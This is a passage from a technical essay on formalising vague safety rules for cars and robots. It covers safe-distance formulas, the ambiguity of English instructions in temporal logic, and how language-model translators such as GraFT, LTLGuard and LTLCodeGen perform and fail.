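where t is the time until both cars have stopped. At equal speeds the middle term is zero, so any gap passes. A car following 1 cm behind another at 30 m/s (108 km/h) keeps a safe distance by this formula. Rizaldi and Althoff chose simultaneous braking to keep things simple and say that real drivers need time to react.

The formula also has an error that appears at unequal speeds. If a car at 30 m/s follows one at 20 m/s and both brake at 8 m/s², their stopping distances are 56.25 m and 25 m. The rear car therefore needs a gap of 31.25 m, but the formula gives 37.5 m. The extra 6.25 m is there because the equation has the front car rolling backwards after it stops. Rizaldi, Immler and Althoff (2016), in *A Formally Verified Checker of the Safe Distance Traffic Rules*, corrected this by holding each car still once it stops, and proved their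 conditions with a computer. They still assumed no reaction time.

Rizaldi, Keinholz and colleagues (2017), in *Formalising and Monitoring Traffic Rules for Autonomous Vehicles in Isabelle/HOL*, added it. They separate two tasks: "codification", which puts a rule into logical form, and "concretisation", which says what a predicate like "safe distance" means in measurable terms, and they regard the second as the harder one. In most cases their minimum gap is

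r = vδ + v²/(2a) − w²/(2b)

Here v is the car's own speed, w the speed of the car ahead, δ the reaction time, and a and b how hard the two cars can brake. (A different expression sometimes applies if the rear car has the better brakes, because the two can then touch while both are still moving.) *Formalization of Interstate Traffic Rules in Temporal Logic* (Maierhofer, Rettinger and colleagues, 2020) uses the same formula for German motorways, with a reaction time of 0.3 s for a self-driving car.

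Human drivers get simpler rules. The Hessisches Wirtschaftsministerium's *Bußgeldkatalog* (2025), a guide to traffic fines from the economics ministry of the state of Hesse, recommends half the speedometer: a gap in metres of half the speed in km/h. Fines start only when the gap is less than half of that. In Austria the courts require at least three tenths of the speed in km/h, according to a ruling in JUSLINE's *RS Lvwg 2021/4/22 LVwG-S-985/001-2020* (2021). For two cars that both travel at 30 m/s, the distances are:

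| Rule | Assumptions | Gap | Time at 30 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rizaldi and Althoff | no reaction time, equal brakes | any above 0 m | 0 s |
| Maierhofer and colleagues | 0.3 s; own car brakes at 10 m/s², car ahead at 10.5 m/s² | 11.1 m | 0.4 s |
| German fines | half of the recommended gap | 27 m | 0.9 s |
| Rizaldi, Keinholz and colleagues | 1 s; both brake at 8 m/s² | 30 m | 1.0 s |
| Austrian courts | three tenths of the speed in km/h | 32.4 m | 1.1 s |
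| German rule of thumb | half the speed in km/h | 54 m | 1.8 s |

Much of the spread comes from the reaction time. When both cars have the same speed and brakes, the two braking terms cancel and the formula reduces to vδ, the distance the car covers before its driver reacts. The Austrian number is also a reaction distance, which the courts describe as roughly one second of travel. The German rule of thumb gives nearly twice that, which leaves some margin for a distracted driver or worn brakes. Because a gap of 30 m can be unwise without being punishable, the threshold for fines can be lower than the recommended distance.

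The formulas can allow gaps that drivers are fined for. At this speed, the Hesse guide lists a fine of 160 euros and a one-month driving ban for gaps below 16.2 m. Maierhofer and colleagues' values allow a gap of 11.1 m, so a driver who kept exactly that distance would get both the fine and the ban.

On a stricter reading, "brakes suddenly" also covers the case where the car ahead hits something and stops instantly. At 30 m/s, with a reaction time of 1 s and braking at 8 m/s², the car behind then needs 30 + 56.25 = 86.25 m to stop, far more than the half-the-speedometer rule gives.

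How much real traffic counts as safe depends on the formula. Rizaldi, Immler and Althoff checked 3.9 million data points from a Los Angeles highway and found the gap safe in 99.74% of them. Maierhofer and colleagues examined more than 2,500 vehicles on German motorways and found that only 62.92% kept a safe distance. Reaction time explains only part of the difference, because the roads also differed and the second study counted a vehicle as failing if it lapsed at any point in its recorded drive. *SanDRA* (2025) still uses the formula to check a language model's driving decisions.

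These engineers had an advantage over their colleague on the dock because their duty has a stated purpose, which is to stop behind the car ahead. The avoid set is therefore exactly the set of states in which the cars touch. The safe distance is the boundary of the backward reachable tube around that set, and it follows from measurable reaction times and braking performance. "Don't get near the edge" has no stated purpose. If the foreman cares only about the robot falling off, r can be a few centimetres, because the braking calculation adds the stopping distance. If the aim is to protect people in the truck bay from falling parcels, r depends on how parcels fall.

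Where physics doesn't determine a threshold, lawmakers and courts set one. The German regulation requires a "sufficient" side distance when overtaking, and for cyclists and pedestrians it now fixes this at 1.5 m in towns and 2 m elsewhere. It also allows overtaking only at a "substantially higher" speed. According to the Hesse guide, a court set this at a difference of at least 10 km/h and gave trucks at most 45 seconds to pass. These numbers hold because the people who set them had the authority to do so, not because they follow from the meaning of the words. On the dock, the foreman has that authority, not the engineer.

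### The numbers people and language models give

A foreman who says "a metre" may be picturing 70 cm, so asking people for a threshold in metres has its limits. *FlowBench* (2026), a test of spatial reasoning from images, includes questions about relations, such as which object is closer, and questions with a distance threshold, such as how many objects lie within a given distance. People answered 87.2% of the first kind correctly and 71.3% of the second, and two participants said that judging centimetres from a single image felt unnatural. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 94.2% and 85.6%, but the comparison is rough because people and models saw different subsets of the questions.

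Language models readily give numbers for vague words, but the numbers aren't stable. *Does Slightly Mean Somewhat?* (2026) had a model turn ten words of degree, such as "slightly" and "drastically", into numerical settings for a system. Even with the model's randomness set to zero, four of the ten words produced more than one value over 30 runs, and several words produced the same number. The values also depended on the state of the system, which is sensible because a system near capacity should respond differently from one with plenty to spare. The experiment had no human comparison group, so it can't rule out that people are just as inconsistent.

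The threshold also depends on the form of the question. *Geo-Spatial Concept Probing of Large Language Models* (2026) had models classify distances between places as close or far, and located the distance at which their answers switched. When the models chose among three named places in Britain, all of them switched at 92 to 94% of the median distance in the data. Yes-or-no questions produced a different pattern. The paper's explanation is that the named places act as anchors. On the dock, asking a model whether 0.6 m is near might likewise produce a different threshold from asking it to pick among 0.6 m, 1 m and 3 m.

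*Evaluation of Multilingual Ability to Use Spatial Deictic Expressions in Vision-Language Models* (2026) compared how models and people use words like "this" and "that", whose choice depends partly on distance, and found that agreement with people varied by model. Qwen3-VL 32B came close to people's choices in Japanese and Chinese, while the smaller Gemma 3 4B was farther from people's choices than random guessing in every language tested. A survey of how many metres people mean by "near a drop" would be more useful to an engineer on the dock.

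### A template with a field for the number

Feng, Zhang and Bansal (2025), in *From Words to Safety*, let a language model choose the threshold. Their system takes spoken-style rules for a mobile robot, and the model GPT-4o fills in a template with five fields. For "be extra careful near the stairs" the entries might be:

| Field | Meaning | Possible entry |
|---|---|---|
| type | class of rule | intent |
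| obj | object the rule refers to | stairs |
| buffer | distance to keep | 1.0 |
| vel max | speed limit | 0.5 |
| angular vel max | limit on turning speed | 0.5 |

The rules fall into three classes. Spatial exclusion covers rules like "keep 0.25 m away from cars". Kinematic modulation limits speed, as in "reduce speed near the sofa". Abstract intent covers vague or subjective rules like "be quiet around the bed", which the model must convert into distances and speed limits. Under its prompt, the model should consult the user when a rule is ambiguous or conflicts with another.

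Feng and colleagues gave GPT-4o 12 rules five times each. It asked for clarification in eight of the 60 attempts and filled in the template in the other 52, all of which they count as correct. Anyone can check that for "keep 0.25 m away from cars", but "near the stairs" has no reference value, so "correct" can hardly mean more there than that the right fields contained reasonable numbers.

They then ran the whole system in simulated homes and gardens, five times per rule. A run succeeded if the robot reached its goal within 35 seconds without a collision and without breaking the rule.

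| Rules | Example | Successful runs | Runs that obeyed the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exclusion zones | avoid the swimming pool | 18 of 20 (90%) | 100% |
| Spatial relations | don't go beneath the table | 23 of 25 (92%) | 100% |
| Buffer zones | stay away from chairs | 8 of 10 (80%) | 100% |
| Speed | move slowly near the sofa | 27 of 30 (90%) | 93% |
| Combinations | avoid the table, move slowly on the carpet | 11 of 15 (73%) | 93% |
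| Intent | be extra careful near stairs | 6 of 10 (60%) | 100% |

The first three rows all belong to the exclusion class, and the success figure in the first row is what remains after the timeouts. The intent row covers only two rules, the other being "Fruits can fall from the trees". Its ten runs are compatible with a true success rate from about 26% to 88%, and even that range assumes that five repetitions of the same rule are independent. All four failures were timeouts. Feng and colleagues attribute two to the vision system, which marked too large an area as forbidden, and two to the filter, which kept overriding the planner even though there was a way through. A filter without access to the rules succeeded in none of the ten runs.

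The formulas they print for the avoid sets deserve a closer look. Each rule forbids the states in which l(x) − buffer ≤ 0. If s(x) is the signed distance to the object, v the speed and ω the turning speed, then l is:

- for exclusion, s(x)
- for speed, the smaller of v_max − v and ω_max − ω
- for intent, the larger of the two expressions above

The exclusion formula correctly turns "keep 0.25 m away from cars" into a ban on s(x) ≤ 0.25. But the speed formula doesn't contain s(x) or any other reference to location, so its limit applies everywhere. Under "move slowly near the sofa", a robot that crosses the garden at 1 m/s is in the avoid set. The success rates can't show whether the tested program applied the limit everywhere, because a robot that moves slowly through the whole house also obeys the rule and can succeed if it arrives within 35 seconds.

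A bigger problem is that the buffer is a distance in metres, but the formula also subtracts it from speeds. With a buffer of 0.25 and a limit of 0.5 m/s, the robot already fails at 0.25 m/s. Because the units don't match, writing the speeds in metres per minute would give a different avoid set for the same rule.

For the stairs, the entries in the template above forbid a state if s(x) ≤ 1 and the smaller of 0.5 − v and 0.5 − ω is at most 1. The second condition holds even when the robot is standing still, so the speed limit has no effect, and a rule about taking care near the stairs becomes a ban on coming within a metre of them. In a narrow hallway beside a staircase, the robot could not get through. Feng and colleagues' program may well differ from the printed version, which can be fixed by subtracting the buffer from the distance only. Then l is the larger of s(x) − buffer and the speed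 expression, and a state is forbidden if l ≤ 0. The same formula would also confine "move slowly near the sofa" to the area around the sofa.

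## Sentences with more than one structure

A rule can have two meanings when its grammar lets a phrase belong to different parts of the sentence, even if everyone agrees on the numbers and on which place each word refers to. Fushimi and colleagues study instructions for a robot that moves among marked regions, like "Within 10 seconds, reach B or reach C while avoiding A."

The phrase "while avoiding A" can belong to "reach C" alone or to the whole choice between B and C. The two readings give different formulas:

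- Narrow reading: (eventually, within 10 s, in B) or ((eventually, within 10 s, in C) and (always, for 10 s, not in A))
- Whole-task reading: (eventually, within 10 s, in B or C) and (always, for 10 s, not in A)

Suppose the robot sets off at 0 s, enters A at 3 s, leaves it at 5 s, reaches B at 8 s and stays there. This trace satisfies the narrow reading because the robot reaches B in time and A is off limits only on a trip to C. It violates the whole-task reading because the robot is in A between 3 s and 5 s.

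The whole-task reading is stricter than the narrow reading, which accepts all the same traces and more. If a trace satisfies the whole-task formula, the robot stays out of A for ten seconds and gets to B or C in that time. If it gets to B, the part of the narrow formula before "or" is true. If it gets to C, the part after "or" is true, because the robot also stayed out of A. The trip through A satisfies only the narrow formula.

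Under the whole-task reading, a safety filter's avoid set includes every state in region A during the first ten seconds. Under the narrow reading, entering A isn't a failure, but it rules out C as a destination, so the filter should let the robot into A only if it can still reach B before the ten seconds are up.

### From 40 parse trees to two formulas

Fushimi and colleagues built a translator that returns both formulas. It first parses the sentence with a combinatory categorial grammar, which gives each word a category that determines what the word can combine with. A parse tree records the order in which words and phrases combine. The parser, depccg, scores each tree by how well its word categories and the links between its words fit. The translator keeps up to 40 trees, while most translators settle on a single analysis at this point.

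The next step uses fixed templates to build a formula from each tree. "Reach X" becomes "eventually in X" and "avoid X" becomes "always not in X", both with an empty slot for the time interval. "Or" becomes a logical "or", "while" becomes a logical "and", and "within 10 seconds" fills the slots with the interval from 0 to 10. Every tree uses the same templates, so the formulas can differ only because the trees combine the phrases differently. The result is the narrow reading if "while" joins "reach C" and "avoiding A" before "or" adds "reach B", and the whole-task reading if "or" joins the two destinations first.

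Many of the 40 trees differ in ways that don't affect the logic, so the program rewrites each result in a standard form, discards any that aren't complete formulas, and merges those that are equivalent. It gives each merged formula the sum of its trees' scores, then divides by the total so that the scores of all the formulas add up to 100%. For example, if three trees score 5, 3 and 2 and the first two lead to the same formula, that formula gets 80% and the other gets 20%.

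### What the scores show

Fushimi and colleagues tried the method on 12 sentences. By their count, seven have one reading each: a plain instruction to reach B, two versions of it that add "while avoiding A", two sentences that offer a choice of destinations and two that describe a sequence of stops. The program returned one formula for each. The other five put "while avoiding A" after a choice or a sequence, and have 14 readings in total. The program found all 14 and no others. This is a good check that the method works as designed, but the researchers chose the sentences, wrote the templates and listed the correct readings themselves, so the test is little evidence of how well the method would handle what people say on a loading dock.

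For four of the five ambiguous sentences, the scores were as follows. The table shortens the instructions, each of which ends in "while avoiding A":

| Task | Top-ranked reading: avoid A | Score | Whole-task reading: avoid A | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B or C, both in 10 s | only if it goes to C | 67.7% | for 10 s from the start | 32.3% |
| B in 10 s or C in 15 s | only if it goes to C | 86.3% | for 15 s from the start | 13.7% |
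| B in 10 s and then C in 15 s | for 15 s after reaching B | 99.0% | for 25 s from the start | 1.0% |
| B in 10 s, then C in 15 s, then D in 5 s | for 5 s after reaching C | 93.4% | for 30 s from the start | 0.6% |

The last sentence also has a middle reading, with a score of 6.0%, in which the robot must avoid A for 20 s after reaching B.

In all four cases, the top-ranked reading applies the ban on A to only one part of the task and is the weaker rule. In the sentence about B and then C, for example, the robot reaches B by 10 s at the latest, so the next 15 seconds fall within the first 25 seconds of the run. A robot that stays out of A for all 25 seconds therefore satisfies both readings. A system that kept only the best parse, or kept several and chose the one with the highest score, would enforce the weaker rule for all four sentences.

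The fifth sentence asks for B in 10 s and then C in 15 s or D in 5 s while avoiding A. It has five readings because "and then" and "or" can also combine in two ways:

| Destinations | Avoid A | Score |
|---|---|---|
| B, then either C or D | for 15 s after reaching B | 50.0% |
| B, then either C or D | only if it goes to D | 47.9% |
| B, then either C or D | for 25 s from the start | 1.5% |
| either B then C, or just D | only if it goes to D | 0.5% |
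| either B then C, or just D | for 25 s from the start | 0.01% |

These percentages measure how strongly the parser supports each reading, not how likely the speaker was to mean it. The first two sentences in the earlier table offer the same choice of destinations, but the first puts a single time limit at the front, while the second puts one after each destination and allows five more seconds for C. With these changes the whole-task reading falls from 32.3% to 13.7%, though neither change seems to give a speaker any reason to care less about keeping the robot out of A on the way to B. A system that dropped every candidate below 5% would also lose the whole-task reading of all three sentences that contain "and then", and the user would never see it.

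People may even prefer the opposite reading. Randall and Solan (2023), in *Legal Ambiguities*, asked 63 people about sentences such as "Athletes and photographers with their gear waited by the van." In 89.4% of the answers both groups had gear, and in 9% only the photographers did. When the ending suited the last noun better, as in "with their cameras", 77.8% of answers still applied it to both. The experiment used lists of nouns, not choices between two actions, so the result may not carry over to "reach B or reach C", but it gives designers no reason to trust a parser that tends to apply the ending only to the last item.

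Judges disagree about such sentences too. In *Lockhart v. United States* (2016), the US Supreme Court interpreted a law that listed three kinds of offence and ended with "involving a minor or ward". The majority applied the ending only to the last offence, and the dissenting judges applied it to all three. Randall and Solan think the dissenters had the more natural reading. They also discuss a Californian law that allowed schools to dismiss a teacher for "a felony or … any crime involving moral turpitude". They think the ending there applies only to "crime", because the law's evident purpose was to keep anyone who had committed a serious crime away from children. The purpose of a safety rule could settle its structure in the same way. If A is a hole in the floor, the foreman surely wants the robot to avoid it on the way to B as well.

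### When a duty starts and ends

Fushimi and colleagues also gave the five ambiguous sentences to ChatGPT, using GPT-5.4 Thinking in March 2026, with a new chat for each sentence. It returned 14 formulas, of which 11 matched a reading on their list. It found every reading of three sentences, four of the five readings of the sentence with D as an alternative, and neither reading of the sentence about B and then C. For that last sentence, one of its formulas was:

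eventually, within 10 s (in B and eventually, within 15 s (in C and always, for 15 s, not in A))

In ChatGPT's formula, the requirement to avoid A is inside the condition for reaching C, so it starts only when the robot reaches C. Suppose the robot reaches B at 6 s, crosses A between 10 s and 12 s, and gets to C at 16 s, where it stays. The formula accepts this run, although the robot drove through A between B and C, where both correct readings prohibit it. The formula is also too strict after the robot reaches C. If the robot instead goes from B to C without touching A and then drives through A at 23 s, the run fails the formula but satisfies the reading that prohibits A only for the 15 seconds after B.

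Another of ChatGPT's formulas banned A for 15 s where the whole-task reading needs 25 s. A robot that reaches B at 9 s, crosses A at 18 s and reaches C at 22 s would satisfy that formula. The comparison included only one attempt at each of five sentences, too few to show how often a language model makes such mistakes, and Fushimi and colleagues note that a different prompt could change the result. In the tests in *Zero and Few-shot Semantic Parsing with Ambiguous Inputs* (2023), older models that could produce one reading of a sentence tended never to produce the other.

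The method with fixed templates avoids these errors, but it settles some questions of timing that the English leaves open. The researchers list "Reach B within 10 seconds and then reach C within 15 seconds" as unambiguous, and its formula measures the 15 seconds from the arrival at B. A speaker could also mean 15 seconds from the start. A robot that reaches B at 9 s and C at 20 s is in time under the first reading but five seconds late under the second. Keeping more parse trees can't reveal this ambiguity, because every tree uses the same template for "and then", and that template determines when the 15 seconds begin.

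The templates also determine when a ban ends. In the opening example, the ban lasts the full ten seconds, so a robot that reaches C at 4 s and then drives through A at 7 s breaks the whole-task rule. Many people would read "while avoiding A" as covering only the trip. That reading needs a different formula, "(not in A) until (in B or C), within 10 s", which isn't among the candidates.

Asking the user when a period starts is no help if the translator then ignores the answer. In the example from Fang and colleagues with the signals x1 and x2, the system asked when "the next 30 seconds" began, and the user replied that they began the first time x1 exceeded 0.2. But the final formula was:

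if (eventually, between 10 and 150 s, x1 > 0.2) then (always, from 0 to 30 s, x2 < 0.5)

In this formula, the 30 seconds begin at time zero. If x1 first exceeds 0.2 at 100 s, the user wants x2 to be low from 100 s to 130 s, but the formula checks x2 only during the first 30 s of the run. The condition on x2 has to be nested inside the part about x1 so that the 30 seconds begin when x1 exceeds 0.2.

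### "Unless"

A single word can also hide a choice of structure. Suppose the foreman says, "Stay out of the bay unless the light is green." This could be a standing condition, which applies afresh at every moment, or a ban that ends for good the first time the light turns green:

- Standing condition: always (not in the bay, or the light is green)
- Ban that ends: (not in the bay) until (the light is green), or always (not in the bay)

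The last part of the second formula handles a light that never turns green, in the same way as the earlier fix for the truck that never arrives. Logicians call an "until" with this addition a weak until, and *Tracking and managing deemed abilities* (2021) defines it this way.

If the light is green from 10 s to 20 s and the robot drives in at 30 s, the standing condition rejects the trace because the light is no longer green. The ban that ends accepts it because the light has already been green once. The standing condition is stricter because it includes the other reading's only requirement, that the robot stay out of the bay until the light first turns green. For a traffic light, the foreman almost certainly means the standing condition. For "Stay out of the bay unless the inspector has cleared it", one clearance is probably enough to end the ban.

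*Bridging Natural Language and Formal Specification* (Ma, Wen and colleagues, 2025) translates a real aerospace requirement into LTL. Under the requirement, a navigation system running on two sensor modules must use a weighted average of their angles unless it switches to a single module or the GPS signal returns. GPT-4o made the exceptions part of the condition: always (if both modules are active and neither exception holds, use the average). The reference formula uses "until" instead: always (if both modules are active, use the average until one of the exceptions holds). Ma and colleagues count GPT-4o's formula as a serious error.

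Both formulas require the average whenever both modules are active and neither exception holds, because the "always" at the front restarts the "until" at every moment when both modules are active. They differ if the modules stop being active before an exception occurs, since the reference formula still requires the average then. The reference formula also uses the ordinary "until", which requires one of the exceptions to happen eventually. GPT-4o's version is closer to the English on this point, because a system that computes every angle correctly still violates the reference formula if both modules keep working and GPS never comes back.

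People often confuse the two kinds of "until". In *Little Tricky Logic* (2022), a study of how people misunderstand LTL, this was the most common mistake participants made when judging whether traces satisfied formulas.

It can also be unclear whether a rule with "unless" covers the case where the exception holds. Troquard, De Sanctis and colleagues (2023), in *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic, and Cultural Rules*, consider a care robot that should open the curtains unless the user is undressed. They translate this as "if the user is not undressed, open the curtains", which doesn't specify what to do if the user is undressed. Many people would conclude that the curtains then stay closed, but Troquard and colleagues argue that the sentence only suggests this, because a speaker can take the suggestion back without contradiction. For example, someone who says "Ana attends the meeting unless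 she is in Rome" can add that she may join remotely from Rome. Similarly, the full rule for the care robot has it open the curtains anyway if the undressed user is highly distressed.

The stronger translation, "exactly when not", would be absurd on the dock. It would require the robot to be outside the bay whenever the light wasn't green and inside whenever the light was green, even if the robot had nothing to do there.

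### "Every" and "a"

Rules that contain both "every" and "a", like the earlier example "Every agent can prevent a breach", can also be ambiguous. In "A child climbed every tree", an example from *Quantifier Scope Interpretation in Language Learners and LLMs* (2025), one child may have climbed all the trees, or different children may have climbed different ones. People tend to prefer the reading that follows the order of the words, which here is the one with a single child. Native speakers process such readings more efficiently, and children learn them earlier.

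This preference doesn't reliably lead to the safer rule. In "A worker must watch every robot", the word order suggests that one worker watches them all. This is the stricter reading, since it also guarantees that every robot has somebody watching it. In "Every robot must have a worker watching it", the word order suggests the weaker reading, which allows a different worker for each robot.

Negation makes the problem worse. One of the test sentences from Aruta and colleagues is "Every rover can guarantee that it will never enter a hazardous area." Their linguistic analysis gives two readings. In the first, each rover can stay out of some hazardous area, possibly a different one for each rover. In the second, there is one area that all the rovers can stay out of. On a site with three hazardous areas, under either reading, a rover could drive into two of them. Anyone who gave this as a safety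 rule would mean that the rovers must stay out of all three.

The reference formulas are more sensible, with a predicate for being in any hazardous area. The two formulas differ in whether each rover can guarantee safety on its own or all the rovers can guarantee it as a team. If each rover can do it alone, the team can too, because every rover can follow its own plan. The reverse isn't always true. A rover on a narrow track might be able to stay clear only if the one behind it brakes, so only the team can guarantee safety.

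Aruta and colleagues told the models to list every reading of such sentences and marked an answer correct only if it included all of them. GPT-5.4, with worked examples in its prompt, got 68% of the 31 sentences with two readings right, and their best fine-tuned model got 63%. On sentences with one reading, the systems scored between 85% and 88%. In most of the errors on the two-reading sentences, the models gave only one reading or merged both into a single formula. With only 31 sentences, each two-reading score could be off by about 17 percentage points, so the gap between the two models is too small to show which is better, but both do clearly worse on sentences with two readings.

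### When neither reading is stricter

For many of the sentences so far, a cautious engineer who couldn't ask the speaker could choose the strictest reading and know that the robot would obey the others as well. Some sentences have no strictest reading. Suppose the foreman says, "Avoid the boxes with the cart." A cart came in this morning with a load of boxes, which now stand by the wall, and some other boxes stand by the door. "With the cart" can describe how to do the avoiding or which boxes to avoid:

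- always (distance from the cart to the nearest box > r)
- always (distance from the robot to the nearest box that came with the cart > r)

| Trace | Keep the cart away from all boxes | Keep away from the cart's boxes |
|---|---|---|
| The robot leaves the cart behind and drives up to the boxes by the wall | accepts | rejects |
| The robot pushes the cart up to the boxes by the door | rejects | accepts |

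Each reading accepts a trace that the other rejects, so neither implies the other. Using a larger threshold r for one reading does not enforce the other.

The same thing happens in the five-reading sentence from Fushimi and colleagues. A robot that goes straight to D in 3 s without entering A satisfies both readings that allow "just D" and fails the three that require B first. A robot that reaches B at 8 s and D at 12 s without entering A satisfies those three and fails the other two. The strictest reading in each group bans A from the start, but neither of these strictest readings implies the other. A robot that reaches B and then C on time and stays out of A for 25 s satisfies all five, so this engineer can at least find a plan that is right whatever the speaker meant.

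On the dock, the robot can obey both readings by keeping the cart away from every box and staying away from the boxes by the wall. But then it can't bring the cart to the boxes by the door or pick up the ones by the wall, and the foreman probably wanted it to do one of those jobs.

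## Translating English into temporal logic

A program that receives "Avoid the boxes with the cart" can reject the sentence, return a formula for each reading, or return a formula for only one reading. Most translators return a single formula, unlike the parser that keeps up to 40 trees. They produce it in different ways, so they mistranslate different sentences.

### One sentence through the usual steps

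Suppose the foreman's next rule is "If a person is on the dock, stop within 2 seconds." Many systems translate such a sentence in three steps, which William English, Chase Walker and colleagues (2025), in *GinSign*, call lifting, translation and grounding:

1. Lifting replaces the phrases that describe conditions with placeholders: "If prop_1, prop_2 within 2 seconds."
2. Translation turns the remaining words into operators: always (if prop_1, then (eventually, within 2 s, prop_2)).
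3. Grounding puts real conditions back in place of the placeholders. Here prop_1 becomes "a person is on the dock" and prop_2 becomes "the robot's speed is 0".

Sentences about docks, traffic lights and pumps look much alike once the placeholders are in, so a translator can learn the logic from fewer examples. The finished formula is:

always (if a person is on the dock, then (eventually, within 2 s, speed is 0))

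No word in the sentence corresponds to "always". The translator adds it because a safety rule applies throughout the run. A common error is to reverse the "if":

always (if (eventually, within 2 s, speed is 0), then a person is on the dock)

This formula has the same placeholders and operators and is grammatical. But a robot satisfies it by never stopping, no matter how many people it drives past, and violates it by parking on an empty dock.

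Even the correct formula doesn't keep the robot still while someone is on the dock. If a person stays there from 10 s to 60 s, the formula requires only that the robot stand still at some point in every two-second stretch, so the robot can halt for an instant every two seconds and creep forward in between. To keep it still, the last part of the formula has to be "eventually, within 2 s, (speed is 0 until nobody is on the dock)", with a weak until in case the person never leaves. The foreman surely meant this, but "stop" doesn't specify for how long, just as it didn't at the pedestrian crossing.

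Lifting also hides vague words. "Don't get near the edge" becomes "Never prop_1" and then "always (not prop_1)", which is a correct translation of the lifted sentence. The ambiguity of "near" and "the edge" is now inside prop_1, so a translator tested on lifted sentences never has to resolve it. *ReasonSTL* (2026) reviews earlier work and finds that most of it uses such yes-or-no placeholders, without measured signals, units or thresholds. Most of it also targets LTL, which measures time in steps instead of seconds. If a step lasts half a second, "within 2 seconds" becomes "now or in one of the next four steps".

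### Controlled English

The oldest approach is to restrict what people may write. Hadas Kress-Gazit and colleagues built robot controllers from a small set of permitted English sentences, each with one fixed translation. NASA's requirements tool FRET does the same for engineering projects, with a restricted language called FRETish. In FRETish, the dock rule would look something like "If person_on_dock the robot shall within 2 seconds satisfy stopped." According to *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic* (Newcomb and Ochoa, 2026), FRET turns such sentences into temporal logic with time limits. Other programs then check the formulas, for example to see whether any system could meet all the requirements at once.

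A controlled language has no rule for "Avoid the boxes with the cart", so the program rejects the sentence and the writer has to rephrase it. Rejection is probably the safest response to an unclear sentence, and it requires no judgement from the program. But the writer has to do more work. Newcomb and Ochoa point out that engineers must learn the template language, the assumptions behind it and the cases it can't handle.

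A fixed meaning may also differ from the one the writer had in mind. The designers of a controlled language have to decide whether "if a person is on the dock" applies at every moment someone is there or only at the moment someone arrives. Under the second reading, a robot that stops one second after a person arrives and drives off two seconds later, with the person still on the dock, has not broken the rule. The chosen meaning will be in the manual, but a foreman who hasn't read it gets no warning, because the sentence is valid under either reading.

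### Trained translators

The next systems learned from pairs of sentences and formulas. *NeuroSTAR* (Saha, Woodlief and colleagues, 2026) describes early programs that only sorted sentences into a fixed list of patterns, and later ones that wrote the formula themselves. DeepSTL, from 2022, was a neural network that translated English requirements into STL. NL2TL, from 2023, split the work into two steps. First, the language model GPT-3.5 lifted the sentence, which means it replaced specific phrases with placeholders, so "You have an apple until you eat it" became "prop1 until prop2". Then T5, a smaller model trained on lifted pairs, translated the result into a formula.

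A model like T5 writes a formula one symbol at a time, scoring every symbol in its vocabulary at each step. It usually outputs one high-scoring formula, even when the English sentence is ambiguous. Which reading it produces depends on the pairs of English sentences and formulas it was trained on.

Lifting can cause errors of its own. *Grammar-Forced Translation of Natural Language to Temporal Logic using LLMs* (English, Simon and colleagues, 2025) shows GPT-4o dropping the word "eventually" while rewriting a sentence with placeholders, perhaps because the result sounded more natural. The translator that follows can't recover the lost word. The paper's system, GraFT, avoids this by never rewriting the sentence. A small model only labels each word with the number of its placeholder, or with zero if it has none, so the words between the placeholders stay as they were.

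### Language models with a prompt

Engineers can now give a general language model the sentence, a few worked examples and a request for a formula. This needs no training and works on ordinary English. The model will nearly always produce something plausible, but *Neurosymbolic Auditing of Natural-Language Software Requirements* (2026) warns that a translator may "silently commit" to one reading of a requirement that has several. Ma and colleagues found that when a requirement doesn't specify the timing, models tend to default to a plain "eventually". The rule "If a person is on the dock, stop" would then allow the robot to stop an hour later.

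Which reading the model picks can depend on the examples in its prompt. In *LTLGUARD*, Andresel, Mateis and colleagues (2026) tested the sentence "Whenever a and b do not hold, c holds eventually." The condition could mean that neither a nor b holds, or that at least one of them fails. Their system adds similar translated sentences from a collection to each prompt. The model chose the "at least one fails" reading when the collection contained a near-copy of the sentence translated that way, and the "neither holds" reading when it did not. Changing the formula stored with the near-copy could also produce a third and a fourth version.

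This difference matters if a is "the lights work", b is "the alarm works" and c is "the robot is parked". When the lights are broken and the alarm works, the rule from the first prompt sends the robot to its parking place, while the rule from the second lets it carry on. The person who stated the rule cannot know that the reading depended on an example in a file. The same effect is useful to a company that phrases its rules consistently, because its engineers can store the readings they want.

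A newer alternative, presented in *Efficient Natural Language to Temporal Logic Translation for Real-Time Physical AI* (Schön, Banse and colleagues, 2026), replaces free writing with multiple-choice questions that a classifier can answer on a robot with little computing power. Unless "unclear" is one of the options, the classifier has to choose a definite answer to every question, even when the English sentence is unclear.

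### Making the output well-formed

Language models sometimes write formulas with a missing bracket or operand, which verification programs cannot read. Researchers have found several ways to prevent this, some of which also check the formula against other rules.

GraFT prevents grammatical errors as the model writes the formula. T5 normally chooses each symbol from a vocabulary of 32,182. GraFT tracks the partial formula and gives every symbol that would break the grammar a score of minus infinity, which leaves between one and 20 candidates. After "always (", for example, a closing bracket is impossible, but a placeholder or "not" is allowed. The same restriction applies in training, so the model doesn't have to learn to avoid impossible symbols. With 2,000 training examples, GraFT translated 99.1% to 99.9% of sentences correctly on three benchmarks.

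When English and colleagues trained GraFT on two of the benchmarks and tested it on the third, accuracy fell to between 21.2% and 63.2%. GraFT's grammar rules out bad syntax, so syntax errors can't explain the drop. The grammar would accept both the correct dock formula and the reversed one. A sample translation in the same paper turns "Go to the red room and push the box into the green room" into "eventually (red_room and eventually green_room)". This treats "and" as "and then", which is sensible here, but the grammar would also have accepted a formula with no order.

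*LTLCodeGen*, by Rabiei, Kumar and colleagues, describes a method of the same name that relies on language models having seen far more Python code than temporal logic. The model writes a short Python function that calls ready-made operations such as "ltl_always" and "ltl_imply", and running the function prints the formula. If the code has an error, the program sends the error message back to the model for another try. This produced no syntax errors on 45 instructions for a real robot. With GPT-4o, the robot completed all 35 tasks with explicit instructions, such as "Go to the table and avoid chairs", and seven of the ten with vaguer instructions. With the smaller GPT-4o-mini, it completed none of those ten, although every formula was syntactically valid.

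One of the vague instructions was "It's valentine's day and I have no date. Let's watch a romcom." The hard part is working out that the robot should go to the television, which is a different problem from choosing between two readings of a safety rule. Python can't solve either problem. It runs both "ltl_imply(stopped, person)" and "ltl_imply(person, stopped)".

Andresel and colleagues combined several of these aids in LTLGuard, a system for small models that companies can run on their own computers. It can put the grammar in the prompt, block ungrammatical symbols, add similar examples and return parser errors to the model. They tested different combinations on 70 requirements:

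| Model | Aids | Valid formulas | Formulas with the expected meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | none | 67 | 48 |
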